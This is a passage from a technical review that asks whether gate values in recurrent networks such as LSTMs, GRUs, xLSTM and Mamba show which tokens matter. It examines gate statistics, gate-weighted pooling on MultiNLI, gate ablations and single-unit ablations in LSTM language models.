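Wang and Jiang do not say whether the standard deviations are taken over individual gate entries or over averages per token. If they are taken over individual entries, the averages per token vary less, and the classes overlap less, than the reported deviations suggest. But deviations of about 0.1 would be small for individual entries, so averages per token seem more likely.

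The difference is also small compared with the other factors in the equations. The average content word's gate is 21% larger than the average stop word's, but a content vector 17% smaller would cancel that difference. A little forgetting would cancel it too. The forget gates in this network average around 0.5, so in a typical unit a content word's weight falls from 0.347 to about 0.17 one word later, well below the 0.287 of a stop word the network has just read.

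A difference in average gate values between stop words and content words may not reflect importance alone. Stop words are less important on the whole, but they are also far more frequent and have different embeddings and neighbours. A network could learn a low gate for "on" and apply it in every sentence. If the premise is "The cat is on the table" and the hypothesis is "The cat is under the table", the preposition decides the label, but an average over all stop words doesn't show whether the gate rises for it.

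The high value at "not" is the best sign that the gates respond to more than word class, since "not" is a stop word. But the gate could be high at every "not", even where the word changes nothing. A better check, which Wang and Jiang don't report, would compare the same word in two contexts. If the match-LSTM works as they believe, the input gate at "cat" should be higher when the premise is about a dog than when it is about a cat.

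Some evidence suggests that frequency alone does not produce these differences. Fan and colleagues also recorded the gates of GRUs on their task with two informative tokens, here among 98 filler tokens. In a run that learned the task, the gates on average kept more of the old state at filler tokens and wrote more at the informative ones. In a run that failed, with the same tokens at the same frequencies, the averages for the two kinds of token were not clearly separated. These are single runs, however, and the failed network had learned little of any kind.

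Other kinds of gate show similar patterns by word class. *Inducing Grammars with and for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) added a gate to a translation model to control how much information about the source sentence's syntax reaches the decoder, the part that writes the translation. The norm of this gate is highest just before a verb and lowest just before the end of the sentence, and the paper concludes that translating verbs requires structural information. *What Layers When* (2025) describes a Transformer with learned gates for skipping computation. In some of its middle attention layers, the gates are higher at numbers than at other tokens, and prepositions tend to have the lowest values. In its feed-forward layers, the gates are high for nearly every token. These averages describe classes of words and may not hold for a particular word in a particular prediction.

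### Forget gates and remembered mismatches

Wang and Jiang also averaged the forget gates by label, and got 0.446 (standard deviation 0.123) for entailment, 0.507 (0.148) for neutral and 0.536 (0.170) for contradiction. They suggest that the network keeps important mismatches in memory, discards good matches, and predicts entailment if it reaches the end with no mismatch in memory. In one example, the premise describes a dog leaping after a Frisbee, and the hypothesis is "A cat washed his face and whiskers with his front paw". The forget gates are consistently high from the first "his" onwards, which they attribute to the need to retain the mismatches between "cat" and "dog" and between "washed" and "jumping".

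Under the same assumptions, a randomly chosen contradiction has a higher average forget gate value than a randomly chosen entailment 67% of the time, but a higher value than a randomly chosen neutral pair only 55% of the time.

The average forget gates are also too low to retain much of the mismatch over the eight words that follow "washed". If a unit's forget gate stays at the contradiction average of 0.536, less than 1% of what the unit stored at "washed" is left at the end ($0.536^8 \approx 0.007$). At the entailment average, about 0.2% is left. To keep half of the mismatch, a unit needs a forget gate of about 0.92 at every step. The gates in this example may well be above the contradiction average, but they would have to be far above it. If Wang and Jiang are right about the mechanism, a minority of units with gates near 1 probably retain the mismatch, and an average over 150 units is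 a poor way to find them.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Detecting that "cat" does not match "dog" changes the network's hidden state, and that change may raise the forget gate values whether or not the increase helps preserve anything.

These results also fit badly with reading a low forget gate as a sign of importance. On that reading, words in entailed hypotheses would tend to be the most important, because their forget gates are lowest, but Wang and Jiang think those are the matches the network discards. They drew no important conclusion about the output gates, noticing only that the values seemed to rise and fall with the input gates and tended to be higher.

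### How the values are spread over units

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs with one to three layers to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or the Linux kernel source code. For each gate of each unit, they recorded the fraction of time its value was below 0.1 (left-saturated) or above 0.9 (right-saturated).

Karpathy and colleagues found that some forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time. None was consistently below 0.1, so every cell retained some information at least part of the time. No output gate was consistently open or closed. Many gates in the second and third layers were close to binary, while most values in the first layer were intermediate. This difference between layers appeared in all their models, and they struggled to explain it.

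A forget gate that stays above 0.9 for every character is essential for long memory, but its value doesn't show which characters matter. First-layer gates receive the current character directly, so their values are the easiest to tie to one character, but these gates are also the least decisive. Gates in the upper layers receive hidden states that already combine many characters.

Even forget gates above 0.9 can differ greatly in how much they retain. One cell tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks, over passages of about 230 characters. Unless the network refreshes the value, a forget gate of about 0.997 would keep half of it over that distance, while a gate of 0.91 would keep less than a billionth.

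*Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) repeats the count for a small GRU that processes arithmetic expressions. A GRU's reset gate scales the old state when the network computes new content. In several units, this gate was near zero much of the time, so their new content at those times depended almost entirely on the current input.

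In *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training*, Li, He and colleagues (2018) recorded the input and forget gates in the first decoder layer of an ordinary German-to-English translation LSTM. Across 10,000 sentence pairs, the gate values were spread out, and most were far from 0 and 1. They also averaged the gates at each word of some sample sentences. The input gates sometimes averaged less than 0.5 even at a meaningful word like "wrong". Li and colleagues saw this as a defect that would make the network fail to take in such words and translate badly. The low averages could equally mean that gate values are a poor measure of what the network takes in, because a word with a low gate can still have a large content vector.

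They then trained the same architecture to push its input and forget gates towards 0 or 1. During training they replaced each of these gates with

$$
\sigma\!\left(\frac{z + \ln U - \ln(1-U)}{0.9}\right),
$$

where $z$ is the sum that normally goes into the sigmoid and $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. When $z$ is near zero, the noise decides whether the gate comes out high or low. The network gets a dependable gate only by making $z$ strongly positive or strongly negative. They left the output gates alone, because performance dropped when they pushed those as well.

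The new input gates clustered near 1, and their average was fairly high at every word in the samples. German-to-English translation improved from 31.00 to 31.95 BLEU, and English-to-German improved from 21.89 to 22.43. Perplexity on Penn Treebank fell from 57.3 to 56.1.

This is probably the most damaging observation for the input-gate version of the gate reading. Words surely differ in how much they matter to a translation, yet input gate values hardly differ between words in the retrained network, which translates slightly better than the original. This shows that the architecture and the task leave the pattern of input gates largely undetermined, and that the training method can change it. It is not an example of the approximate rescaling derived earlier, because the retrained network does not compute the same function as the original.

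The retrained forget gates were low mostly at function words, punctuation and clause boundaries. Li and colleagues sensibly interpret this as the network clearing its memory when a clause ends. Treating a low forget gate as a sign of importance would rank commas and conjunctions among the most important tokens in the sentence.

When values are spread this widely, an average per word can also hide units that behave in opposite ways. Suppose one unit has an input gate of 0.9 at "dull" and 0.1 at "plot", and another has the reverse. Both words then have an average of 0.5 and a gate norm of 0.906, although each unit's gate value differs sharply between them. Trained networks do contain specialised units. Besides the quotation cell, Karpathy and colleagues found one that tracks line length, and *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) identifies cells that carry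 a subject's grammatical number to a distant verb. The same problem arises in *Forgetting Transformer* (2025), which adds a forget gate to attention. It shows one head where the gates suppress almost everything except nearby tokens and another where attention reaches across the whole context, so an average of the two would not describe either head.

### Gate activity and phoneme boundaries

In speech, researchers can compare gate values with events known independently of the network, such as the boundaries between phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. Wu and King (2016), in *Investigating Gated Recurrent Networks for Speech Synthesis*, trained a 256-unit LSTM to turn a description of a text into the acoustic features of speech. The average of its forget gates peaked at these boundaries. This did not surprise them, because the input features already encoded where each phoneme begins and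 ends.

In *Gate Activation Signal Analysis for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Chung and Lee (2017) used gate activations to predict phoneme boundaries in speech. They trained networks with 32 recurrent units in the encoder to reproduce their acoustic input, without phoneme labels, on 4,620 utterances from TIMIT, a corpus with marked phoneme boundaries. On 1,680 test utterances, they averaged each gate over the units, calculated the change from one frame to the next, and predicted a boundary wherever this change peaked above a threshold. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 20 milliseconds of a marked boundary.

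The predictions were scored with the R-value, which penalises a method for marking too many boundaries. The more familiar F1 score does not do this well. For example, marking a boundary every 40 milliseconds gets an F1 of 71.07 but an R-value of only 30.53.

| Source of the predicted boundaries | R-value |
|---|---|
| GRU update gate | 82.54 |
| Conventional clustering | 81.61 |
| LSTM forget gate | 79.15 |
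| GRU reset gate | 78.94 |
| LSTM input gate | 70.75 |
| A boundary every 80 milliseconds | 62.17 |
| LSTM output gate | 61.97 |

These results use the best threshold, so they somewhat overstate how well the gates perform. Still, the forget gate clearly carries information about the structure of the speech, and the comparison with evenly spaced boundaries is stronger evidence of this than a plot would be. The LSTM's output gate does no better than those evenly spaced boundaries, which are placed without using the audio.

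The forget gate's score may not reflect importance. Conventional clustering finds the boundaries better than the LSTM's forget gate does, so they are largely detectable from the sound itself. The gates may change there only because their input changes. The network also has to reproduce every frame, so there is no reason to think it relies more on the frames at boundaries.

Networks also differ in whether forget gate values rise or fall at boundaries. In Wu and King's network they peak at phoneme boundaries, so the cells keep more of their previous state there, while in Li and colleagues' network they drop at clause boundaries. A rule for detecting boundaries from forget gate values in one network would therefore fail on the other.

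Wu and King also trained versions of their network without particular gates. When they fixed the input gate at 1, listeners had no significant preference between the two voices (46.7% chose the full LSTM and 42.3% the simpler one). When they removed the forget gate, 74.3% preferred the full LSTM and 20.3% the simpler one. The input gate's variation from frame to frame therefore seems unnecessary for this task.

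### Gates in newer recurrent models

The 7-billion-parameter language model that Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2025) describe in *xLSTM 7B* has a single input gate and a single forget gate for each head, with eight heads in each of 32 blocks. That gives 256 input gates per token and removes the need to average over units within a head. Reading them is harder in other ways, because the input gate is the exponential of a raw value $\tilde{\imath}_t$ that can lie anywhere between −15 and 15. To keep such numbers manageable, the model divides by a running maximum:

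$$
m_t = \max\{\ln\sigma(\tilde{f}_t) + m_{t-1},\ \tilde{\imath}_t\}, \qquad i_t = \exp(\tilde{\imath}_t - m_t),
$$

where $\tilde{f}_t$ is the raw value of the forget gate. The gate value $i_t$ that the software computes therefore depends on what came before. A token with a raw value of −2 has a gate of 1 if it sets a new maximum, and a gate of 0.14 if the maximum stands at 0. A plot of $i_t$ would show a large difference between two tokens with the same raw value.

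According to *Tiled Flash Linear Attention* (2025), a cell with an exponential input gate switches from suppressing its input to passing it on at a raw gate value of around −8, where the exponential is about 0.0003. In an LSTM, a gate with an activation of 0.0003 would be almost fully closed. The layer that normalises the cell's output seems to affect where the switch happens, so the raw value cannot be interpreted from the gate alone.

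In Mamba, the step size $\Delta_t$ controls both writing and forgetting, with one value per token for each channel or head. A large step size nearly resets the state in favour of the current token, and a small one preserves the state. *Training-free Token Reduction for Vision Mamba* (2025) uses $\Delta_t$ to measure importance. It averages $\Delta_t$ over the features of each image patch and ranks the patches by this average to decide which ones to merge. The justification is the role of $\Delta_t$ in the update, so the method treats the gate value itself as evidence of importance.

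In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) compared the gates for relevant and distractor tokens of the same kind, a comparison missing from the work on stop words. They gave two Mamba-2 language models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, a name to look up and then a phonebook. The relevant tokens were the digits of that person's number, and the distractors were the digits of everyone else's. Because all of these tokens are digits, neither word class nor frequency can explain a difference between their gates.

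The average gates separated the relevant digits from the distractors much better when the word "target" marked the right entry than in the plain phonebook. Accuracy was also higher with the mark, which more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phonebooks. Gate values were therefore associated with successful retrieval in this task, and when Yarden and colleagues swapped gate values between the two versions, accuracy changed with them.

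However, the gates responded to relevance late. Yarden and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise the relevant entry from the model's internal values at each layer. Without the mark, it took nearly ten layers before the classifiers could fully identify the entry as relevant from the token's representation, and the gates took several layers more. In the early layers, the gate at a decisive digit mostly reflects that the token is a digit. An average over all layers would mix these gates with later ones that do respond to relevance. The averages also include phonebooks where the model gave the wrong number, so they don't show how well the gates single out the right digits when the model answers correctly.

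## Sentence vectors weighted by gate values

Some researchers have used gate values inside a model as weights for combining the hidden states of a sentence into one vector. If large gate values mark the words that matter, a classifier should be more accurate with this vector than with one that weights all words equally, so higher accuracy would count as evidence for this interpretation of the gates.

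### Ways of pooling hidden states

A BiLSTM produces one hidden state per token, so longer sentences give more vectors, but most classifiers need an input of fixed size. Pooling turns the hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ into a single vector. Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, compare the usual methods:

- The last-state method joins the forward LSTM's state at the last word to the backward LSTM's state at the first word.
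- Average pooling takes the mean, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t h_t$.
- Max pooling takes the largest value of each entry anywhere in the sentence, so different entries can come from different words.
- Learned attention takes a weighted average, $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$, with weights

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}},$$

where the score $s_t$ is the dot product of $h_t$ with a learned vector.

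With the last-state method, information about a word in the middle of a sentence reaches the classifier only through the recurrent steps that follow it in either direction. The other methods give every hidden state a direct route to the classifier. Researchers also combine methods. *Multi-Cast Attention Networks for Retrieval-based Question Answering and Response Prediction* (2018) joins the average-pooled and max-pooled vectors, which consistently worked better in its experiments than either alone.

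### Gate norms as weights

Chen and colleagues built their gated attention for a 2017 competition on MultiNLI that required entrants to encode each sentence separately, with no attention between premise and hypothesis. Their encoder is a three-layer BiLSTM. They take the gates of the top layer, join the forward and backward gate vectors at each word, and compute one of these sentence vectors:

$$
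v_g = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\lVert i_t\rVert}{\sum_{j}\lVert i_j\rVert}\,h_t, \qquad
v_g = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\lVert 1-f_t\rVert}{\sum_{j}\lVert 1-f_j\rVert}\,h_t, \qquad
v_g = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\lVert o_t\rVert}{\sum_{j}\lVert o_j\rVert}\,h_t .
$$

In each case the weights are positive and sum to one, as in learned attention.

Besides the analogy with human memory, they had a practical reason to use gate norms as weights. Earlier sentence encoders used "inner attention", in which a small extra network computes the weights from the hidden states. An LSTM already computes its gates, so gate norms need no extra parameters and very little extra computation.

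Chen and colleagues concatenate $v_g$ with the average-pooled vector $v_a$ and the max-pooled vector $v_m$, giving $[v_g; v_a; v_m]$ for each sentence. The classifier receives these vectors for both sentences, along with their absolute difference and element-wise product. It can therefore learn small weights for the gate-weighted part and still use the other two summaries of the same hidden states.

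Weighting a hidden state by the norm of $o_t$ applies the output gate twice, because the hidden state is already $o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$. If two words have the same cell state but output gates of 0.8 and 0.4 in every dimension, their hidden states differ by a factor of two and their contributions to $v_g$ by a factor of four. In the forget-gate version, the forward forget gate at the first word helps set that word's weight even though it has nothing to erase. The same is true of the backward forget gate at the last word.

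### The ablation on MultiNLI

Chen and colleagues used the input gate in their main system, tried the other two gates, and then removed parts of the system one at a time.

| System | In-domain accuracy | Cross-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Input-gate weights | 73.5 | 73.6 |
| Forget-gate weights | 72.9 | 73.1 |
| Output-gate weights | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| No gated attention | 72.8 | 73.6 |
| No character-based embeddings | 72.9 | 73.5 |
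| No difference and product features | 69.7 | 69.2 |
| No word embeddings | 65.6 | 66.0 |

Weighting by the input gate adds 0.7 points in-domain and nothing cross-domain. The output gate adds 0.9 in-domain but loses 0.2 cross-domain, and the forget gate adds 0.1 in-domain but loses 0.5 cross-domain. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017), the organisers' account of the competition, likewise reports that gated attention helped somewhat, but only in-domain.

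The in-domain test set has 9,796 sentence pairs, so 0.7 points is about 69 pairs. The uncertainty of that gap depends on how often exactly one of the two systems is right, which Chen and colleagues do not report. If it happened on 15% of the pairs, the standard error of the gap would be

$$\sqrt{0.15/9796} \approx 0.0039,$$

or 0.39 points, and the gap would be 1.8 standard errors. That is borderline even before allowing for differences between training runs.

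Two runs of the same system also differ, because training starts from random weights. Chen and colleagues trained five models from different starting points for an ensemble, but they report only the ensemble's accuracy (74.9 on both test sets), not the variation among the five. Maini and colleagues trained on 10,000 reviews from the film site IMDb and found a standard deviation over five runs of between 0.3 and 0.8 points, depending on the pooling method. If the standard deviation were 0.5 points on MultiNLI, the difference between two single runs of the same system would have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the same as the input gate's gain. This is only a rough guide, because MultiNLI has about 390,000 training pairs and the spread on IMDb shrank as the training set grew.

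The rows may not have been scored on the same test pairs. According to Nangia and colleagues, the competition's final scores came from 75% of the test labels, while the evaluation pages that stayed open afterwards use all of them. Chen and colleagues mark the input-gate system as a competition entry, but not the row without gated attention. If the unmarked scores came from the open pages, the difference in test pairs alone could easily shift the comparison by a quarter of a point.

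A later paper from the same group gives another indication of the noise in these scores. In *Enhancing Sentence Embedding with Generalized Pooling*, Chen, Ling and Zhu (2018) trained a three-layer BiLSTM with max pooling alone, which scored 73.6 in-domain and 73.0 cross-domain. The 2017 system without gated attention used both average and max pooling and scored 72.8 and 73.6. Neither system uses gate weights, yet the one with only max pooling scored 0.8 points higher in-domain, though some settings may differ between the two papers. The ablation's difference of 0.7 between two single runs is therefore weak evidence and does not establish that gate weights help.

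Other choices in these systems had larger effects. Removing the difference and product features lowered the in-domain score by 3.8 points. Nangia and colleagues report that another team gained more than 2.5 points on both development sets by replacing average pooling with max pooling. The single model with the highest in-domain score, 74.5, did not use attention within the sentence.

On SNLI the input-gate system reached 85.5%, the best result reported at the time for a model that encodes the two sentences separately. The previous best was 84.6%. Chen and colleagues give no SNLI result without gated attention, so the improvement cannot be credited to the gates. In the 2018 paper, three baselines without gated attention also beat the old record, with 85.3% for max pooling, 85.0% for average pooling and 84.9% for the last states. The comparison isn't exact because the 2018 encoder was larger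 (the paper lists its own sentence vectors as 1,200-dimensional and the gated model's as 600-dimensional).

### How flat the weights can be

Gate norms may also be a poor choice of weights because they vary so little. Chen and colleagues do not report the weights their system assigned, but the averages that Wang and Jiang found in their match-LSTM give a sense of scale. Take a sentence with four content words whose input gates are all 0.347 and four stop words whose input gates are all 0.287. The number of units cancels out of the formula, and the weights are

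$$
\frac{0.347}{4(0.347+0.287)} \approx 0.137 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.287}{4(0.347+0.287)} \approx 0.113 .
$$

Uniform weights would be 0.125. The content words together get 54.7% of the weight instead of 50%. If $m_c$ is the mean hidden state of the content words and $m_s$ that of the stop words, then

$$v_g = v_a + 0.047\,(m_c - m_s).$$

The gate-weighted vector $v_g$ is the average-pooled vector $v_a$ plus about a twentieth of the difference between the two kinds of word. It adds very little information because the classifier already has $v_a$. The classifier could in principle subtract one vector from the other and magnify the difference, but it would need large weights of opposite sign.

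The formula also limits how much any word can stand out. MultiNLI premises average about 22 words. If 21 of them have input gates of 0.3 in every unit and one has gates of 1, the highest possible value, that word gets a weight of 1/(1 + 21 × 0.3), or about 0.14. Learned attention doesn't have this limit because it passes its scores through an exponential, so a word whose score is 3 points above the other 21 gets almost half the weight.

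These examples assume that all the units at a word have the same gate value. When they differ, the norm depends on their spread as well as their average. For a gate vector $g$ with $d$ entries, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$,

$$\lVert g\rVert = \sqrt{d\,(\mu^2 + s^2)} .$$

If a word's 600 gate values are all 0.5, their norm is 12.2. If half are 1 and half are 0, the mean is still 0.5 but the norm is 17.3, so that word gets 41% more weight than the first. It also gets slightly more than a word whose gate values are all 0.7, which have a norm of 17.1. Yet a word that 300 units store completely and 300 ignore is not obviously more important than a word that every unit stores in part.

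This spread across units can affect the weights more than the difference between word classes does. If the gates have a standard deviation of 0.3 across units at every word, the weights in the eight-word sentence become 0.131 and 0.119, even closer to uniform. If the standard deviation is 0.3 at stop words but 0.2 at content words, the stop words get the larger weights, although their average gate is lower. In the retrained translation network of Li and colleagues, where input gates clustered near 1 at every word, weighting by input gates would give nearly a plain average.

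### Gates built for pooling

Wieting and Gimpel (2017), in *Revisiting Recurrent Networks for Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings*, used a separate gate with its own parameters, instead of the gates inside the LSTM. Their gated recurrent averaging network (GRAN) runs an LSTM over the sentence and uses its hidden state to gate each word's embedding:

$$g_t = \sigma(b + U h_t + V x_t), \qquad a_t = g_t \odot x_t,$$

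where $U$, $V$ and $b$ are learned.

The sentence vector is the average of the $a_t$. A variant, GRAN-2, applies the gate to $h_t$ instead of $x_t$. This makes it more like the scheme of Chen and colleagues, although each entry of $h_t$ still has its own gate value.

Wieting and Gimpel tested how well the similarity of two sentence vectors matches people's ratings of how similar the sentences are. The scores below are correlations multiplied by 100, with the best regularisation setting for each model. Wieting and Gimpel trained the models on automatically matched sentence pairs from ordinary and Simple English Wikipedia for the transfer test, and on rated pairs for the other two tests (STS and SICK).

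| Sentence vector | Transfer, 22 datasets | STS, trained on ratings | SICK, trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word embeddings | 68.4 | 80.7 | 85.2 |
| Average of LSTM hidden states | 68.6 | 76.5 | 84.0 |
| GRAN (gated embeddings) | 68.9 | 81.6 | 85.3 |
| GRAN-2 (gated hidden states) | 68.1 | 77.4 | 85.1 |

GRAN scores highest in all three tests, but only by 0.1 to 0.9 over the next best model. Gating the hidden states scores slightly worse than plain averaging in the transfer test and slightly better in the other two. So even a gate trained specifically for pooling brings small, inconsistent gains when it acts on hidden states.

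Wieting and Gimpel also examined GRAN's gates on 10,000 short Wikipedia sentences. They summed the entries of each gate vector instead of taking its Euclidean length, so a vector does not score higher just for being polarised. The sums were highest for proper nouns and numbers. They also varied with a word's role, not only its class. Adjectives averaged 170.6 as the complement of a verb and 121.6 as modifiers of another adjective or a verb. This variation is better evidence of sensitivity to context than the difference between stop words and content words in the match-LSTM.

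In GRAN, however, negation words had some of the lowest gate values of any grammatical role, whereas "not" had unusually high input gates in the match-LSTM. Low values may suit a model that measures similarity by averaging words, since two sentences that differ only by "not" have the same topic. But "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a reader who used GRAN's gates as a general guide to importance would overlook it.

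Later designs relied less directly on gate values. *Long Short-Term Attention* (2018) feeds the input and forget gates into a learned layer inside the LSTM cell, which outputs positive or negative attention values. That layer can learn to give a large input gate a small or negative attention value, so the design does not depend on large gates marking important tokens. In 2018, Chen, Ling and Zhu replaced gate weights with generalised pooling, which learns a separate attention weight for every entry of every hidden state. It reached 86.6% on SNLI, and 73.8% and 74.0% on MultiNLI. They list the gated system's 85.5% for comparison but did not test gate weights again. On the SNLI development set, the best version with a separate weight for each entry reached 86.8%, against 86.4% for the best version with a single weight per word, so the detail that a norm discards may help slightly.

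### Plain averages and persistence

A different argument connects gates to pooling without using gate values as weights. *Attentive Language Models* (Salton, Ross and Kelleher, 2017) added learned attention over past hidden states to an LSTM language model. The model performed well, but its attention was spread almost evenly over those states. *Persistence pays off* (Salton and Kelleher, 2018) argues that this even attention was useful because the LSTM had already selected which information to keep. If its gates keep some information for three steps, that information is present in three hidden states, so a plain average counts it three times. The paper therefore replaces the learned attention with an average of the hidden states before the current one.

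The expansion of the cell state shows how far this argument holds. If the output gates are open and the tanh is ignored, averaging the states amounts to averaging the cell states:

$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} c_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{t=j}^{n} w_j^t\Big)\odot\tilde{c}_j .
$$

The inner sum adds up a token's accumulated weight at every step from the token to the end of the sentence. In a unit whose forget gate stays at $f$, it equals $i_j(1 + f + f^2 + \dots + f^{\,n-j})$. For a word with 19 others after it, this is 8.8 times the input gate value if $f$ is 0.9, and 2.0 times if $f$ is 0.5. The average therefore favours what the gates keep, but it also favours early words, because their weight is summed over more steps. With $f$ at 0.9, a word with two others after it gets 2.7 times its input gate value.

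This view of forgetting is almost the opposite of the one behind the $1 - f_t$ weights. Salton and Kelleher treat a high forget gate as a sign that the material already in memory is important, whereas Chen and colleagues treat a low one as a sign that the current word is important. Both could be true of the same network, but a long run of high forget gates means something very different under each method.

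On Penn Treebank, the averaging model had a test perplexity of 69.9, against 70.1 for the better of two versions of learned attention, and used slightly fewer parameters (14.1 million against 14.5 million). On WikiText-2, a larger dataset of Wikipedia text, averaging did worse, at 71.3 against 69.7. Each model has a single score, so the difference of 0.2 on Penn Treebank may be noise. The gap of 1.6 on WikiText-2 suggests that uneven weights help there.

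Salton and Kelleher take the similar results on Penn Treebank as support for their account, but they did not test it directly. They did not measure how long the units kept information, or whether the information kept longest was what helped the predictions. They also did not test the same network without the average, so the size of the average's benefit is unclear. Any summary of the earlier words might help a language model by indicating the topic, even if the gates had not selected its contents. Giving the same average to a recurrent network without gates would help separate these explanations. If that network improved as much, selection by the gates could not be the main reason for the benefit.

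They call the persistence view simplistic and the average a blunt way to apply it. In initial experiments, performance dipped when they averaged over longer stretches of text instead of resetting the average at each sentence.

### Why better accuracy would not be enough

Even if a repeated experiment found that gate weights reliably improve accuracy, this would not show that the weights explain the predictions. Pooling can improve a classifier for reasons unrelated to choosing the right words.

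Maini and colleagues show how large those other benefits can be. After training on 500 IMDb reviews, the training signal that reached the middle of a review in a BiLSTM without pooling had fallen to the order of one millionth. With any kind of pooling, it was nearly the same at every position, because each hidden state had a direct connection to the output. They then trained models on 10,000 reviews with unrelated Wikipedia sentences added on both sides, so that two-thirds of the text was irrelevant:

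| Method | Accuracy, original reviews | Accuracy, review in the middle of Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Last states | 86.6 | 50.3 |
| Average pooling | 87.1 | 84.1 |
| Max pooling | 87.8 | 86.0 |
| Learned attention | 89.0 | 86.7 |

With the last states alone, accuracy on the padded reviews was no better than guessing. Average pooling raised it by 33.8 points and learned attention by 36.4. Average pooling gives every hidden state the same weight, including those at the irrelevant sentences, so its weights cannot show which tokens the model relies on. Someone who compared learned attention only with the last states might credit the whole 36.4-point gain to good weights, even though uniform weights produce most of it.

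The proper baseline for gate weights is therefore uniform weights in the same system. Chen and colleagues' ablation comes close, because the system without gated attention keeps the unweighted average. A closer test would shuffle the trained system's gate weights among the words of each sentence. If accuracy stayed the same, the system would not depend on which word had which weight. Chen and colleagues report no such test.

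Even weights that pass that test may not rank words by their effect on the prediction. As with content vectors in the cell state, a hidden state's effect depends on its size and direction as well as its weight. Each hidden state also carries information from neighbouring words. The classifier also receives the average-pooled and max-pooled vectors, so a word with a tiny gate weight can decide the prediction by supplying the maximum for a few entries of the max-pooled vector, $v_m$.

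The input-gate and output-gate systems have the same average accuracy on the two MultiNLI test sets (73.55%), so accuracy also gives no reason to trust one gate's ranking of the words in a sentence over the other's. The rankings can differ, because nothing in the formulas makes them match.

Chen and colleagues trained the whole system together, so errors in the final label could also adjust the gates to work as pooling weights. A high gate norm in such a network might mean that the classifier benefits from the hidden state at that word. An ordinary LSTM does not use the norm, so the success of gated pooling would not show that its gate norms indicate which words it relies on.

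## Experiments that remove or alter gates, units and tokens

Several groups have removed or altered gates, single units or tokens to test how the output changes. Plots of gate values and the accuracy of gate-weighted pooling do not show this. Some of these experiments, however, measure which parts of the architecture are necessary rather than which tokens a prediction relies on.

### Which gates an LSTM needs

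Greff and colleagues compared the standard LSTM with eight variants, each with one change. The tasks were labelling short frames of speech, transcribing handwriting from pen movements, and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales. For each of the nine designs on each task, they trained 200 networks with randomly drawn settings, 5,400 in all, and compared the best tenth. This let them find settings that suited each design, which Levy and colleagues did not do for the simplified versions in their ablations.

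Fixing the forget gate at 1, so that the network never erased anything, made results significantly worse on all three tasks (speech, handwriting and music). Fixing the input gate or the output gate at 1 made them significantly worse for speech and handwriting but not for music. Replacing the forget gate with $1 - i_t$, so that the input gate also controls forgetting, made no significant difference on any task. Greff and colleagues suspected that language modelling would behave like music, in which case it would hardly need the input gate.

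In *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018), van der Westhuizen and Lasenby kept only the forget gate:

$$
c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = c_t .
$$

The version they tested writes somewhat more than this at each step. Averaged over ten runs, it beat the LSTM at recognising handwritten digits pixel by pixel (99.0% against 98.5%), at the same task with the pixels shuffled (92.5% against 91.0%), and at classifying heartbeats (89.4% against 87.4%). They expected the full LSTM to do better at predicting the next word, so these results may not carry over to text. The network still has something like an input gate, because the factor $1 - f_t$ controls how much it writes.

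These experiments measure how important a gate is to the architecture. If $\theta$ stands for the weights of the full network, $\theta'$ for the weights of a network trained without the gate, and $\bar{L}$ for the average error on a test set, they measure

$$
\bar{L}(\theta') - \bar{L}(\theta).
$$

The reliance of one prediction on token $t$ is instead

$$
s_\theta(x) - s_\theta(x^{(t)}),
$$

where $s_\theta$ is the model's score and $x^{(t)}$ is the text $x$ with that token changed. The two quantities can come apart completely. In the music task, networks without an input gate did as well as the others, and their predictions surely still depended on some notes more than on others.

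*M²RNN* (2026), which describes a recurrent language model whose memory is a matrix, calls the importance of forget gates well established. This claim is about their importance to the architecture. The model uses one forget gate per head because a separate gate for each dimension brought only marginal improvements.

A forget gate that stays near 1 at every token may also be partly left over from initialisation. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby set the initial gate values from the expected length of the dependencies. For images of 784 pixels, their units with the longest memory start with a forget gate of about 0.9987, which keeps 97% of the state over twenty steps. Training does not always undo these starting values. In *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), an LSTM whose forget gates started near 0.998 was trained for 10,000 steps and still had not learned to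 add two marked numbers in a sequence of 500. A version with an extra gate, designed to make extreme gate values easier to leave, solved the task.

### Two units that carry grammatical number

Experiments on a single trained network address the question more directly, because the weights stay the same. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz and colleagues tested a language model with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. They gave it the beginnings of sentences, such as "The boy near the cars", and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "greets" than to "greet". They then repeated the test with the activation of each of the 1,300 units set to zero, one unit at a time.

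Removing one unit in the upper layer hurt accuracy when the subject was singular, and removing another unit in that layer hurt it when the subject was plural. No other unit's removal consistently reduced accuracy to around chance in the hard sentences, where the noun between subject and verb differs from the subject in number.

| Sentence type | Unit removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
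| The boy near the cars greets | Singular | 87.2 | 54.2 |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | Singular | 91.2 | 54.0 |
| The boys near the car greet | Plural | 92.0 | 48.0 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | Plural | 99.2 | 63.7 |
| The boys near the cars greet | Plural | 99.0 | 78.3 |
| Sentences from a corpus | Plural | 93.9 | 75.3 |

In the simplest sentences, such as "The boy greets", removing either unit cost less than 10 points.

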